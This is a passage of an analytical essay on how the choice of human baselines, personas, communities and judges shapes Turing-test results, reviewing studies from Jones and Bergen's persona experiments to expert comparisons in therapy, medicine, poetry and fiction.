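Judges in the 2024 experiment still mistook paid participants for AI. One was completely certain that a real person was an AI because the replies were slow and the witness wouldn't say exactly where they grew up. Judges' most common reasons for calling a witness an AI, whether or not it was human, included that it seemed to be forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality.

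Jones and Bergen expect the human pass rate to depend on what judges think machines can do. People are easy to recognise when machines imitate them poorly, but judges become more suspicious of everyone as machines improve. The human pass rate of about two thirds is therefore specific to these judges in these years, not a fixed property of people.

In their 2024 paper, Jones and Bergen note that the two-party format removes "the confound of the third player's humanlikeness", since no human competitor can raise or lower the machine's score. But comparing that score with the human pass rate brings the problem back, because the human pass rate depends on who the human witnesses were.

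### A teenager who doesn't try very hard

The evaluator also chooses what sort of person the machine pretends to be. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier report of the student and crowd-worker experiments, includes the full persona prompt. The character is 19, nerdy and introverted, likes video games and internet culture, and doesn't know much about the world. It doesn't try very hard to convince anyone it is human. It leaves out apostrophes and final full stops, uses some slang, and mostly replies in fewer than five words.

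With a minimal prompt that left out the persona, GPT-4.5's overall win rate fell from 73% to 36%, and Llama's fell from 56% to 38%. The minimal prompt still gave the models the rules of the game, recent news and details of the interface, so the drop came from losing the persona rather than background information. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt didn't do significantly better than ELIZA in either population.

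Jones and Bergen selected this character over several rounds of testing. In their 2023 study, they tried 45 combinations of model, prompt and a setting that controls how random the replies are. GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on the prompt, and telling it to make more spelling mistakes generally helped. The most successful prompt described someone young, sassy and laconic who typed mostly in lower case, and they adapted it for the 2024 experiment. For the 2026 study, they tested five prompts and seven models on their public website and kept the persona and the two models that did best.

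Choosing the best of many candidates usually exaggerates how good the winner is, because part of its score is luck. Jones and Bergen corrected for this by testing the chosen prompt again on new participants, with preregistered hypotheses. But the comparison was still uneven, because the machine played a character the researchers had selected for seeming human, while the human witnesses were whoever had signed up.

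*Human or Not?* gave its bots many characters, including Maria, a witty 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who made mistakes in English and was bad at maths, and Moses, who threatened his partner with locusts. In their 2023 study, Jones and Bergen tried one of the game's published prompts with GPT-4, which passed in only 21% of 43 games. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a persona from a two-minute game between strangers may not convince people during five minutes of questioning.

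The best-known persona is Eugene Goostman, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy played by a chatbot. In 2014, the chatbot convinced 33% of the judges at a Royal Society competition that it was human. Jannai and colleagues recall that some critics thought the developers had chosen a young non-native speaker so that judges would forgive bad grammar and gaps in knowledge. Vladimir Veselov, one of the developers, said that a 13-year-old is old enough to know some things but too young to know everything. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the bot how many legs a camel has, it answered between two and four, perhaps three.

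Goostman's persona gave judges a reason to excuse the program's limitations. The 19-year-old persona hides GPT-4.5's abilities, since the model would otherwise write long, correct, well-punctuated answers. But both personas lower the judge's expectations and make a poor answer seem natural.

Short replies also leave the judge with less evidence. If the model kept to fewer than five words in each of about four replies, the judge had to base the decision on fewer than 20 words. A talkative persona would have given the judge more evidence, even if it imitated a person no better.

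### When a persona is fair

Jones and Bergen defend the prompt by arguing that every AI system needs some instructions, and that without any, a language model would say it was an AI. They add that developers could train a model to behave this way permanently, and that it would be odd for the verdict to change as a result. Segersven and Henttonen likewise treat the researcher's prompt as part of the machine's performance, and in their Finnish test they had the model write its own role prompt. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what appearing human-like requires.

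These arguments seem right about who deserves credit for the imitation, but which people the machine resembles is a separate question. A model that plays the same introverted teenager in every game does not behave like a population of students, most of whom presumably aren't introverted gamers who answer in four words. It resembles the crowd workers, whose mean age was 39, even less. Yet the persona did better among crowd workers, so fitting in with the other witnesses can't have been the main reason for its success. Perhaps students know better how a real 19-year-old writes, although the experiments don't test this.

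Whether the persona is fair depends on what the evaluator wants to know. It is fair for testing whether a fraudster could use a model to pass as a person online, because a fraudster can invent the most convincing character available. A test with an awkward persona would underestimate the danger. Cameron Jones draws this kind of conclusion when he says that people talking to strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human.

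If the question is whether the model talks like people in general, giving it a persona amounts to choosing the human who is easiest to imitate. A fairer comparison would match the two sides, either by using introverted 19-year-olds who type tersely as the human witnesses or by having the machine play a range of characters drawn from the population that supplies the witnesses. For Goostman, the matching baseline would have been Ukrainian 13-year-olds writing in English. Judges might well have found it hard to recognise them as human, but Goostman's suggestion that a camel has three legs would probably still have stood out.

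Another weakness of using a single persona is that judges may come to recognize it. Each judge in the five-minute experiments was due to meet the same character twice, once played by each model. Jones and Bergen checked whether judges did better the second time and found no significant effect in either group. However, a judge who played 50 games would surely notice that many of the participants seemed to be shy teenagers.

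### Can tricks beat a real person?

One objection to the persona is that it let the models win with superficial tricks, such as slang and missing apostrophes. Jones and Bergen accept that style mattered, because it was the most common kind of reason judges gave, but they conclude that a model can't succeed through tricks alone, even if it might fail for superficial reasons. In a three-party game, seeming plausible isn't enough, because the machine has to appear "more human than half of the real people it is compared to".

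A machine can pass a two-party test by giving the judge no particular reason for suspicion. In a three-party test, the judge can put the same question to a real person, who has real memories and a real sense of humour. Hiding the usual signs of a chatbot only removes a disadvantage that the person never had. Temtsin and colleagues, among others, had found that judges picked out older language models more than 90% of the time in this format. In 2026, some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic, but it still lost about three quarters of its games.

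But the argument assumes that judges base their decisions on something deeper than style. If judges treat slang as a sign of humanity, and the machine uses more slang than people do, the machine will beat real people because of the trick, and including a person in the game won't prevent this. Something like this happened in the 2023 study, where judges often cited informal language when they decided that a machine was human, but rarely when they decided that a person was. Jones and Bergen concede much of the point elsewhere in the 2026 paper by explaining that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human.

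The test is also easier for the machine when the human witness gives the judge little to go on. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* describes *Human or Not?* as a very simple version of the test in which humans don't perform well, and makes most of the same criticisms of Jones and Bergen's 2024 study. In the 2026 experiments, the human witnesses were supposed to convince the judge that they were human, but they received the same credit or pay whether they succeeded or failed. Most played several times. Some were probably bored, and some may just write short, flat messages to strangers. When both witnesses are terse, the judge has very little evidence, and a missing apostrophe could easily decide the game.

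The effort that human witnesses make could greatly change a machine's win rate. Suppose 60% of the witnesses are bored and lose to the machine in 90% of their games, while the other 40% make an effort and lose only 20%. The machine's overall win rate is 62%, so it has beaten more than half of the people, as Jones and Bergen require. But if the researchers had recruited only people who made an effort, the same machine would have won 20% of its games, worse than ELIZA's actual record.

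Nobody knows how accurate this account is. Boredom alone doesn't easily explain GPT-4.5's 69% win rate among students, because witnesses from the same student population beat ELIZA more than 80% of the time and beat GPT-4.5 without the persona 72% of the time. Bored witnesses would have lost more of those games too. Boredom could more easily explain Llama's results, since Llama only matched the students.

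Anyone could sort the public transcripts by how much the human witness wrote and check whether the models won mainly against people who wrote very little. Short messages are an imperfect sign of boredom, and a witness may also have written little because the judge decided early and ended the conversation. Still, if Llama's win rate among crowd workers fell well below 50% without the tersest witnesses, its 65% would be due more to them than to its imitation of a teenager.

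## Language, culture and membership of a community

Jones and Bergen's students may have caught more machines because they could ask about things that students know. The *sociological imitation game*, a research method that Harry Collins and Robert Evans developed at Cardiff University, is built around this kind of shared knowledge. Members of a group try to tell whether a hidden person is one of them or an outsider pretending to belong. The pretender is usually human, but the method is also useful for thinking about machines because the experimenter must first decide which community the pretender should come from.

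### Insiders and pretenders

Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*, describe a basic game with three players from two groups. The judge and one witness belong to the group under study, and the other witness, the pretender, doesn't. The judge typically asks six to eight questions and then decides which witness is the pretender. The researchers encourage judges to ask about experiences they think only their group has, and discourage them from trying to work out who is lying. The researchers don't need to know much about the group, because its members write the questions and decide which answers are plausible.

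The usual score is the *identification ratio*:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (all assessments)

The ratio is 1 if every judge is right, 0 if right and wrong verdicts balance, and −1 if every judge is wrong. When nobody is undecided, a ratio of 0.5 means 75% of the verdicts were right. Undecided verdicts count only in the denominator, so they pull the ratio towards zero. A ratio of zero can therefore mean that the judges split evenly or that they were all undecided. Collins and colleagues often subtract the ratio from one and call the result a pass rate. On their scale, 100% means the judges did no better than chance, so it differs from the pass rate of a two-party test.

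In one experiment, blind people pretending to be sighted had a pass rate of 86%, compared with 13% for sighted people pretending to be blind. If each pass rate is one minus the identification ratio, the ratios were 0.14 and 0.87. Judges who always gave a definite answer would then have been right about 57% of the time against the blind pretenders and more than 93% of the time against the sighted ones. Collins and colleagues attribute the difference to exposure. Blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk, but few sighted people spend much time listening to blind people talk about being blind.

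However, the judges changed along with the pretenders, since sighted people judged the blind pretenders and blind people judged the sighted ones. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) varied the judges and pretenders separately. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once honestly and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Blind people, sighted people and sighted specialists who work with blind people judged the accounts. They saw one account at a time because, when a judge compares two answers, a poor answer from the real member makes the pretender harder to spot. The study found evidence that people can pick up a group's unspoken knowledge by spending time with it.

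Judges also set the questions themselves, and some ask more revealing questions than others. In games about gender at the University of Granada, Collins and colleagues had some students write questions alone and others write them in groups of four. With female judges, the pass rate was roughly half as high when groups wrote the questions. Groups also seem to have written the real members' answers, so a stronger human baseline may explain part of the difference.

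Similar pass rates can also come from different tests. Straight men pretending to be gay had a pass rate of 65% in Cardiff and 58% in Wroclaw, Poland, which is not a significant difference. But a pretender who did well in one city might have failed in the other, because the judges asked about different things. Polish judges devoted almost twice as large a share of their questions to the witness's life, often asking about coming out, while British judges devoted about twice as large a share to preferences and knowledge.

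### Talking like a physicist

Collins and Evans use these games to study *interactional expertise*, which is fluency in the talk of a field without the ability to practise it. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the idea partly to an argument about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers couldn't be intelligent because they had no bodies. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman almost totally disabled from birth whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as completely fluent in speech. Collins agreed with Lenat about language. He thought a society whose members couldn't sit wouldn't have our concept of a chair, but someone who grew up among people who sit could learn to talk about chairs without ever using one.

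Collins and Evans go further in their *strong interactional hypothesis*. They propose that someone who has learned only a group's language could, in principle, match its practitioners in any test that uses language alone. They call this a bold conjecture and admit that they didn't really believe it when they began testing blind people. They expected to find the point where it failed and were surprised not to.

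One of the first imitation experiments by Collins, Evans and colleagues was on colour blindness. Colour-blind people, who grow up hearing others talk about colour, pretended to have normal colour vision, and people with normal vision pretended to be colour-blind. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) concluded that people well versed in a group's language were indistinguishable from its full members, but people without that background were not.

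Collins then tested himself. He had spent about ten years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from events such as collisions between neutron stars. By 2000 he could argue with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, about the noise in its instruments. Barish said that a four-kilometre detector needed only to match the noise level of a 40-metre prototype, because the extra length would make it sensitive enough. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a configuration the larger detector would need. It hadn't, and Barish accepted that the change could add noise, though he considered this a technical problem rather than a fundamental one.

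*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes the test, in which a gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which set was his, and two thought he was the physicist. The identification ratio was therefore −2/9, or about −0.22, but it is based on only two definite verdicts.

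The human baseline in this test was a single physicist. The organisers banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. These rules suited a test of whether Collins understood the physics. A judge who could set a calculation would probably have identified him at once, since he says he couldn't do one.

By 2015 Collins was attending only about one meeting a year, and he took a longer test to see how much he had forgotten. He answered eight new questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers saw the 72 answers in random order and scored each from one to four, for a maximum of 32 points per person.

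| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |

The gravitational-wave physicists scored Collins close to their colleagues and well above the astronomers. The social scientists who didn't know his work gave everyone about the same mark. Almost any scientific-sounding answer would have satisfied them. But insiders weren't better judges in every respect. One physicist from another field gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and Collins 19, a gap the insiders hardly saw. Collins suspects that his style gave him away.

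Collins thought the physicists had misunderstood why a detector might be put underground, but his own answer was out of date. It had been right ten years earlier, and researchers in the field had changed their view while he was away. A language model that can't look up work newer than its training data could make the same kind of mistake.

### Machines among climbers and Finns

In 2016, Collins, in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, called fluent speech a distant dream for computers. Language models have since become fluent in writing, and they look like an extreme case of interactional expertise, since they can discuss tennis or surgery without having practised either. But Collins had in mind people who learn by talking to experts, and he doubts that reading is enough. His favourite example is a 1996 paper by Joe Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave detection. The paper looked respectable,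 but when Collins asked physicists in the field about it, he found that he was the only one who had read it, because Weber's reputation had fallen so low. Someone who knew the field only from its journals couldn't have known that physicists ignored the paper.

*Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (2025), by Segersven and Arminen, reports a similar gap in a language model tested on rock climbing. According to Segersven and Henttonen, the model used climbing slang fluently and got the facts right, but it couldn't talk convincingly about embodied experiences such as fear and the discipline of training.

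The obvious explanation, that the model has never climbed, may be incomplete, because people who have been blind from an early age can't draw on visual experience and still did well when pretending to be sighted. If the strong interactional hypothesis is right, the model may lack exposure to how climbers talk to each other, since they probably say more about fear than they write down. Alternatively, its training as a polite assistant may make its descriptions of fear sound flat. Adding a human pretender who had spent years among climbers but never climbed would help test the obvious explanation. If that person passed and the model failed, a lack of climbing experience couldn't be the whole explanation.

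Segersven and Henttonen expected their Finnish test to expose a weakness too, and preregistered the prediction that Finnish judges would identify the model, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, more often than chance. One reason was that models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Finns also use AI a lot, so they might recognise its style. In an earlier imitation game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

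Thirty-six people recruited through a university's participant database completed the experiment. Each played judge and witness at the same time, switching between the two roles on one screen. A judge sent every question to another participant and to the model, saw both answers together, and said which was human and how sure they were. After at least three such rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, compared with five minutes for Jones and Bergen's games.

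Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which gives an identification ratio of 1/36, or 0.03. The standard deviation was 0.97, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.30 to 0.36, equivalent to the earlier range of 35% to 68% accuracy.

Jones and Bergen's results for Llama with its persona correspond to identification ratios of about 0.09 among students and −0.29 among crowd workers. Both fall inside the Finnish interval, so the test can't show whether Finns were better or worse than either American group at spotting a machine. The interval does make it unlikely that the Finnish judges were as accurate against ChatGPT 5.2 as American students were against GPT-4.5 without a persona, where the ratio was about 0.45.

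Segersven and Henttonen had predicted the opposite result, so they had no obvious motive to make the test easy for the model. But their wrong prediction doesn't make the estimate more precise.

The judges' reasons are more informative than the final score, because there were 178 rounds of questions and answers. In 23 of them, the judge cited colloquial language, always as a sign that the answer came from a person. Only two of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In one round, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer used "mee", a spoken verb form, and left out a comma. The other, in more standard Finnish, recommended buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge decided that the colloquial answer was the human's.

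Judges relied on language cues, such as grammar and typing errors, in 58 rounds, and their identification ratio in those rounds was −0.35. They did better when they relied on memories, feelings and other signs of a personal life (0.14), or on what they knew about the strengths and weaknesses of AI (0.29). The ratio for the 120 rounds that didn't rely on language is about 0.13. This advantage is small and comes from dropping the worst strategy after seeing the results, but it suggests that some of the model's success came from the judges' outdated idea of how machines write.

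Language had been the most reliable clue in earlier sociological games, where the pretenders were human outsiders who got the local way of speaking slightly wrong. The model, however, wrote more colloquially than many of the real Finns. It was prompted to play a Finn aged 18 to 35 who used everyday expressions and incomplete sentences, whereas the 66 people who registered for the study were aged 19 to 65, with a mean age of 37. Some of them probably wrote carefully because it was a university study. The model may have matched the judges' idea of a Finn better than it matched the Finns in the experiment. The software also helped it by instructing it to write about as much as the human witness had written.

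It is also unclear how far the test measured membership of Finnish society. Collins and Evans ask judges to concentrate on what only their group would know. The Finnish judges could ask anything, and they relied most often on signs of a personal self, in 41% of rounds. A question about advice to a ten-year-old would work equally well in Canada. The test shows that the model can hold a convincing conversation in Finnish, but gives less evidence about whether it knows what Finns know.

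### Which humans?

*Which Humans?*, a 2023 paper by Atari, Xue and colleagues, objects to claims that language models respond like "humans" in general. Psychologists have long had a similar problem with their own samples, many of which come from *WEIRD* (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) societies. People in these societies differ psychologically from most of the world's population. For example, they tend to be more individualistic, more trusting of strangers and less deferential to authority.

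Atari and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT with 94,278 people in 65 nations who took part in the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family, politics and trust. They put the survey questions to GPT, sampled 1,000 responses to each, and kept 262 variables for analysis. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Answers from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest from GPT's.

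For each nation, the researchers also correlated the average human answers with GPT's across all the variables to measure how closely GPT resembled that nation. They then compared these scores with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the nations. GPT generally resembled a nation less the further that nation was from the United States culturally (r = −0.70). Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance (r² = 0.49).

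Wealth may matter at least as much. GPT's resemblance to a nation correlated at 0.85 with both income per person and the United Nations' index of human development, and at 0.69 with internet use. Rich, well-connected countries probably produce more of the text that models learn from. Atari and colleagues also favour this explanation, but correlations across nations can't establish it.

Two psychological tasks gave similar results. In the first, GPT had to pick which two of three things go together. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies are more likely to pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. Over 1,100 runs of 20 such items, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the second task, GPT had to complete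 sentences beginning "I am" as an average person might. Like people in WEIRD societies describing themselves, it mostly gave personal characteristics rather than family relationships and social roles.

GPT was closest to Americans, but that doesn't make it indistinguishable from them. It was an outlier from every nation on two of the main dimensions of the survey data, and no judge tried to tell its answers from a person's. The study also measured GPT's default answers, without telling it to answer like an Ethiopian, for example. Instructions can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as the persona prompts did in Jones and Bergen's experiments.

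Changing the language may not be enough to remove the bias. Atari and colleagues cite *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar et al., 2023), which found that models reflected Western norms even when responding to prompts in other languages. They also warn that larger models won't necessarily be less WEIRD, since most text on the internet still comes from WEIRD societies. The Finnish test used a much newer model but doesn't contradict this, because a model could write perfect colloquial Finnish while expressing the values of an average American. Judges would notice only if they asked about something on which Finns and Americans disagree.

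These findings affect the choice of human baseline as well as the choice of model. If GPT resembles Americans most, then American students and crowd workers should be among the easiest people for GPT to imitate, and passing against them means passing one of the easier versions of the test.

### A local result or a general ability?

Segersven and Henttonen interpret the Turing test as a measure of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world. They list four things that affect the result: what the model knows about that world, its prompt, the knowledge that the human participants share, and what those participants believe about AI. Only the first is entirely a property of the model. On this view, "indistinguishable from humans" is incomplete without specifying which humans and which judges. The gravitational-wave marks support this, since the same answers looked very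 different to physicists and almost identical to outsiders. So does the climbing test, in which a fluent model was unconvincing on a subject that climbers know well.

A possible objection is that this overlooks how many communities a single model can imitate. Collins needed about ten years to pass in one specialism, and his knowledge began to go out of date when he stopped attending meetings. ChatGPT 5.2 passed in Finnish with a prompt it had written itself, although the researchers chose Finland expecting it to be difficult. If models had learned to imitate only Americans, they should have done worse there. A general ability to work out how people in a given place talk, and imitate them, would explain the result better.

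This argument has some force, but the Finnish test supports it less than it first appears. Models are at a disadvantage in Finnish, but Finland is a rich Western country, and GPT's choices in the word-pairing task were already close to those of Finns. The comparison with Finnish Somalis is also uneven, because judges in that game looked for signs of a different upbringing, while judges in the Turing test looked for signs of a machine, and many looked for the wrong ones. They may not repeat this mistake once they learn that models can write slang.

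The two views are also compatible. A general ability could explain why one model passes in many communities, but each pass would still be a result about the people who took part. Testing models in communities that are remote in culture as well as language would show whether the ability is as general as it seems. A pass in Amharic with Ethiopian judges would be much stronger evidence of a general ability than a pass in Finnish, because Ethiopia was among the nations whose answers in the values survey were furthest from GPT's. A Finnish test could also be made harder by drawing all the judges and human witnesses from one small village and having the judges ask about things that nobody has put online.

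## How skilled the humans are

People in the same community differ in ability, so an evaluator who has chosen a community, such as climbers or Finns, must still decide how skilled the human witnesses should be. Turing wanted "rather poor" players for his chess experiment. *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003) instead proposed comparing machines with some of the best scientists in the United States.

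### A test among elite scientists

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, had spent decades on *expert systems*, programs meant to match specialists in narrow fields. He thought the ordinary Turing test mostly measures breadth of knowledge, and he wanted to measure depth of reasoning instead.

In his version, the organisers choose three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a member of the US national academies competes against the computer, and another member from the same field judges. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as they might with a colleague. The players can keep to the field's jargon, so the computer doesn't need to be good at ordinary conversation.

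The computer succeeds if one of the three judges can't reliably tell it from the scientist. How hard this is depends on the number of games, which Feigenbaum doesn't specify. Suppose there are 12 games in each field, and "reliably" means significantly better than chance at the usual 5% level, which takes 10 correct verdicts. A judge who was right 75% of the time would fall short of 10 about 61% of the time, and at least one of three such judges would fall short about 94% of the time, so a machine that was fairly easy to spot would nearly always pass.

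Feigenbaum also saw that a machine could become too good to pass his test. Judges would easily recognise an "ultraintelligent" computer, because it would offer plausible, rigorous theories that no human had reached.

A machine is easier to spot when it is much better or much worse than the humans it is compared with. Suppose (the figures are invented) that judges can score the quality of an answer, and that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Ordinary people average 4, the machine 6 and experts 8. If quality is the only clue and two groups are δ standard deviations apart, the best possible accuracy in a two-party test is Φ(δ/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The machine is two standard deviations from both human groups, so the best accuracy is about 84% against either. Judges could only guess if the humans were competent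 amateurs who also averaged 6.

### Mistaken for human, preferred or better

Evaluators who recruit experts usually want to know more than whether a machine can pass for one. Judges may mistake the machine's work for a person's, they may prefer it, or it may be better. None of these implies the others. For example, a patient could immediately recognise that a chatbot wrote a reply and prefer it to the doctor's, even though it gives the wrong dose.

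An evaluator can learn whether judges are fooled, or what they prefer, just by asking them, but needs outside evidence, such as error counts or patient outcomes, to tell whether the work is better. Few of the studies comparing machines with skilled humans include such evidence.

### Therapists' best replies

Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, gave the human side a good chance of doing well. They recruited 13 professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, and told them their replies would compete with ChatGPT's. Each had a month to answer nine short descriptions of couples' problems. The professionals were split into two groups that voted on each other's replies, and only the winning reply to each of the 18 problems went into the test. The research team chose among ChatGPT's replies in a similar way.

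Each winning reply was chosen from six or seven candidates. If the voters could rank replies perfectly, the winner would on average be about 1.3 standard deviations above the typical reply. The human baseline was therefore closer to a very good reply from a therapist than to a typical one.

The judges were 830 Americans, fewer than a fifth of whom had ever been in couple therapy. For each problem, they saw one reply, from either a therapist or ChatGPT. They correctly identified 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's.

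Hatch and colleagues emphasise that these two figures are only five points apart, but this is the wrong comparison, because the difference would have been zero if the judges had identified both sources 90% of the time. The pass rates are more useful. They were 56.1% for the therapists and 48.8% for ChatGPT, which differ by about seven points. The judges still did poorly, answering correctly about 54% of the time overall.

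The averages also hide large differences between problems. On one, the therapist's reply passed as human 64% of the time and ChatGPT's only 25%. On another, the therapist's reply passed 33% of the time and ChatGPT's 51%, even though other professionals had chosen the therapist's reply partly because they thought it would do well in the Turing test. The experts seem to have been unreliable judges of which replies strangers would take for human.

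The judges also rated each reply on five qualities, such as empathy, with total scores from 5 to 35. ChatGPT averaged 27.7 and the therapists 26.1. The gap was larger between replies the judges attributed to a therapist, which averaged 29.5, and those they attributed to ChatGPT, which averaged 23.8. But the judges rated each reply before guessing its author, so some may have guessed "therapist" because they liked the reply. The larger gap therefore doesn't show that people mark a reply down when they think a machine wrote it.

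These results don't show that ChatGPT is a better therapist, because nobody in the study received therapy. ChatGPT's replies were also nearly twice as long as the therapists', which may have made them seem more thorough.

### Physicians on a forum and at work

The best-known medical comparison used a weaker human baseline. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public, and compared the physicians' replies with a chatbot's. As Hatch and colleagues recount, three health professionals preferred the chatbot's reply 78.6% of the time and rated it more empathetic. The physicians were experts, but they were answering strangers online and didn't know that anyone would compare their replies with a machine's.

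*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025) repeated the comparison with a large online sample, and participants again preferred the chatbot. The physicians' replies seemed more hurried and contained less validation, less praise for seeking help and less medical information. Labels again affected ratings, and participants perceived the most empathy in chatbot replies that they were told a physician had written. Because the researchers supplied the labels, this is better evidence that beliefs about the author change ratings.

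Forum replies may be an easy standard to beat, and a chatbot that beats them could still be worse than a doctor at work. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), assessors rated replies to health questions on ten qualities. More than 90% of the ratings for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were favourable on nine of the ten, and GPT-5 reached the same level on seven. For Reddit replies tagged as coming from physicians, at least 45% of the ratings were unfavourable on nine of the ten.

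*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) compared ChatGPT with physicians who give advice on medication, and this time the physicians did better. Three evaluators, described as a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert, correctly identified 69, 70 and 70 of ChatGPT's 70 replies. Length must have helped, since the median reply was 186 words for ChatGPT and 77 for the physicians. But based on the published ranges, a judge who attributed every reply of more than about 123 words to ChatGPT would have been right only roughly 75% of the time, so the evaluators must have noticed something else as well.

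Two investigators also searched the replies for errors and picked the three most clinically relevant from each side. This comes closer to measuring which replies were better, although the choice was subjective and three examples don't show how often each side made errors.

Evaluators can remove much of the clue that length gives. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) took ten real exchanges from patients' health records and asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human provider had. This makes for a fairer test of whether patients can tell the two apart, but a less useful one of whether they would recognise the chatbot in practice, where it may not have been told to be brief.

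### Famous poets and trained novelists

Even highly accomplished humans can be hard to tell from a machine. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry...*, tested this with ten famous poets, including T. S. Eliot. Readers without expertise in poetry judged five poems by real poets and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had generated in the poets' styles. They were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgments, which is slightly but clearly worse than guessing. According to a press release from Nature Asia, the five poems that readers were least likely to call human were all by real poets.

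Porter and Machery's explanation, quoted in PsyPost's *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry*, is that non-experts found the machine's simpler poems easier to understand and mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence generated by AI. If so, the poets' skill made their poems less likely to be judged human, and amateurs who write simple verse might have passed as human more often than Eliot did, at least with these judges.

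In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities. Those who knew nothing about the authors preferred the machine's poems. Those told that a machine had written the poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, regardless of who had actually written them.

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Ernest Davis (2024) takes a much lower view of the poems. He is a computer scientist, so he isn't a poetry expert either. But his view doesn't necessarily conflict with the readers', because people can enjoy a banal poem.

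In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from written instructions and examples. The researchers then *fine-tuned* ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. In blind comparisons, 28 MFA-trained experts and 516 college-educated general readers chose between a human passage and a machine passage.

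The table shows roughly how often readers chose the machine's passage.

| Machine | Readers | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | MFA-trained | 29% | 27% |
| Prompted models | General | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned ChatGPT | MFA-trained | 74% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned ChatGPT | General | 80% | 70% |

The paper gives most of these results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. For example, 74% corresponds to an odds ratio of 8.16. That ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine by the odds of choosing the human, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. Readers favoured the machine by a little under three to one.

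The trained readers strongly preferred the human writers' work to that of prompted models, but the general readers didn't. An evaluator who recruited only general readers would have concluded that the models already wrote as well as trained writers. The trained readers also agreed with each other far more. Their agreement on writing quality was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The general readers may have missed differences that were obvious to insiders, as the social scientists may have done when they gave everyone's answers about gravitational waves similar marks, or they may just have had more varied tastes.

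Trained readers tended to reject passages that detection software rated as machine-like, and the density of clichés explained part of this tendency. After fine-tuning, it no longer did. The software flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The readers never had to say which passage came from a machine, so the study measured their preferences rather than their ability to detect machine writing.

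The trained readers had also written the human passages, although nobody judged their own work. Any bias they had towards a style learned in similar programmes can't have been very strong, since they preferred the fine-tuned model's passages.

The expert human writers were imitating other authors, which made them a weaker baseline than the word "expert" suggests. A novelist with a distinctive voice might be a mediocre mimic of Han Kang, while the fine-tuned model had been trained on everything she had published. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the task goes beyond pastiche because the writers had to compose something original. Even so, the model didn't have to beat Han Kang's own writing or what the trained writers could produce in their own voices.

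### Moral reasoning, from crowd workers to a professional ethicist

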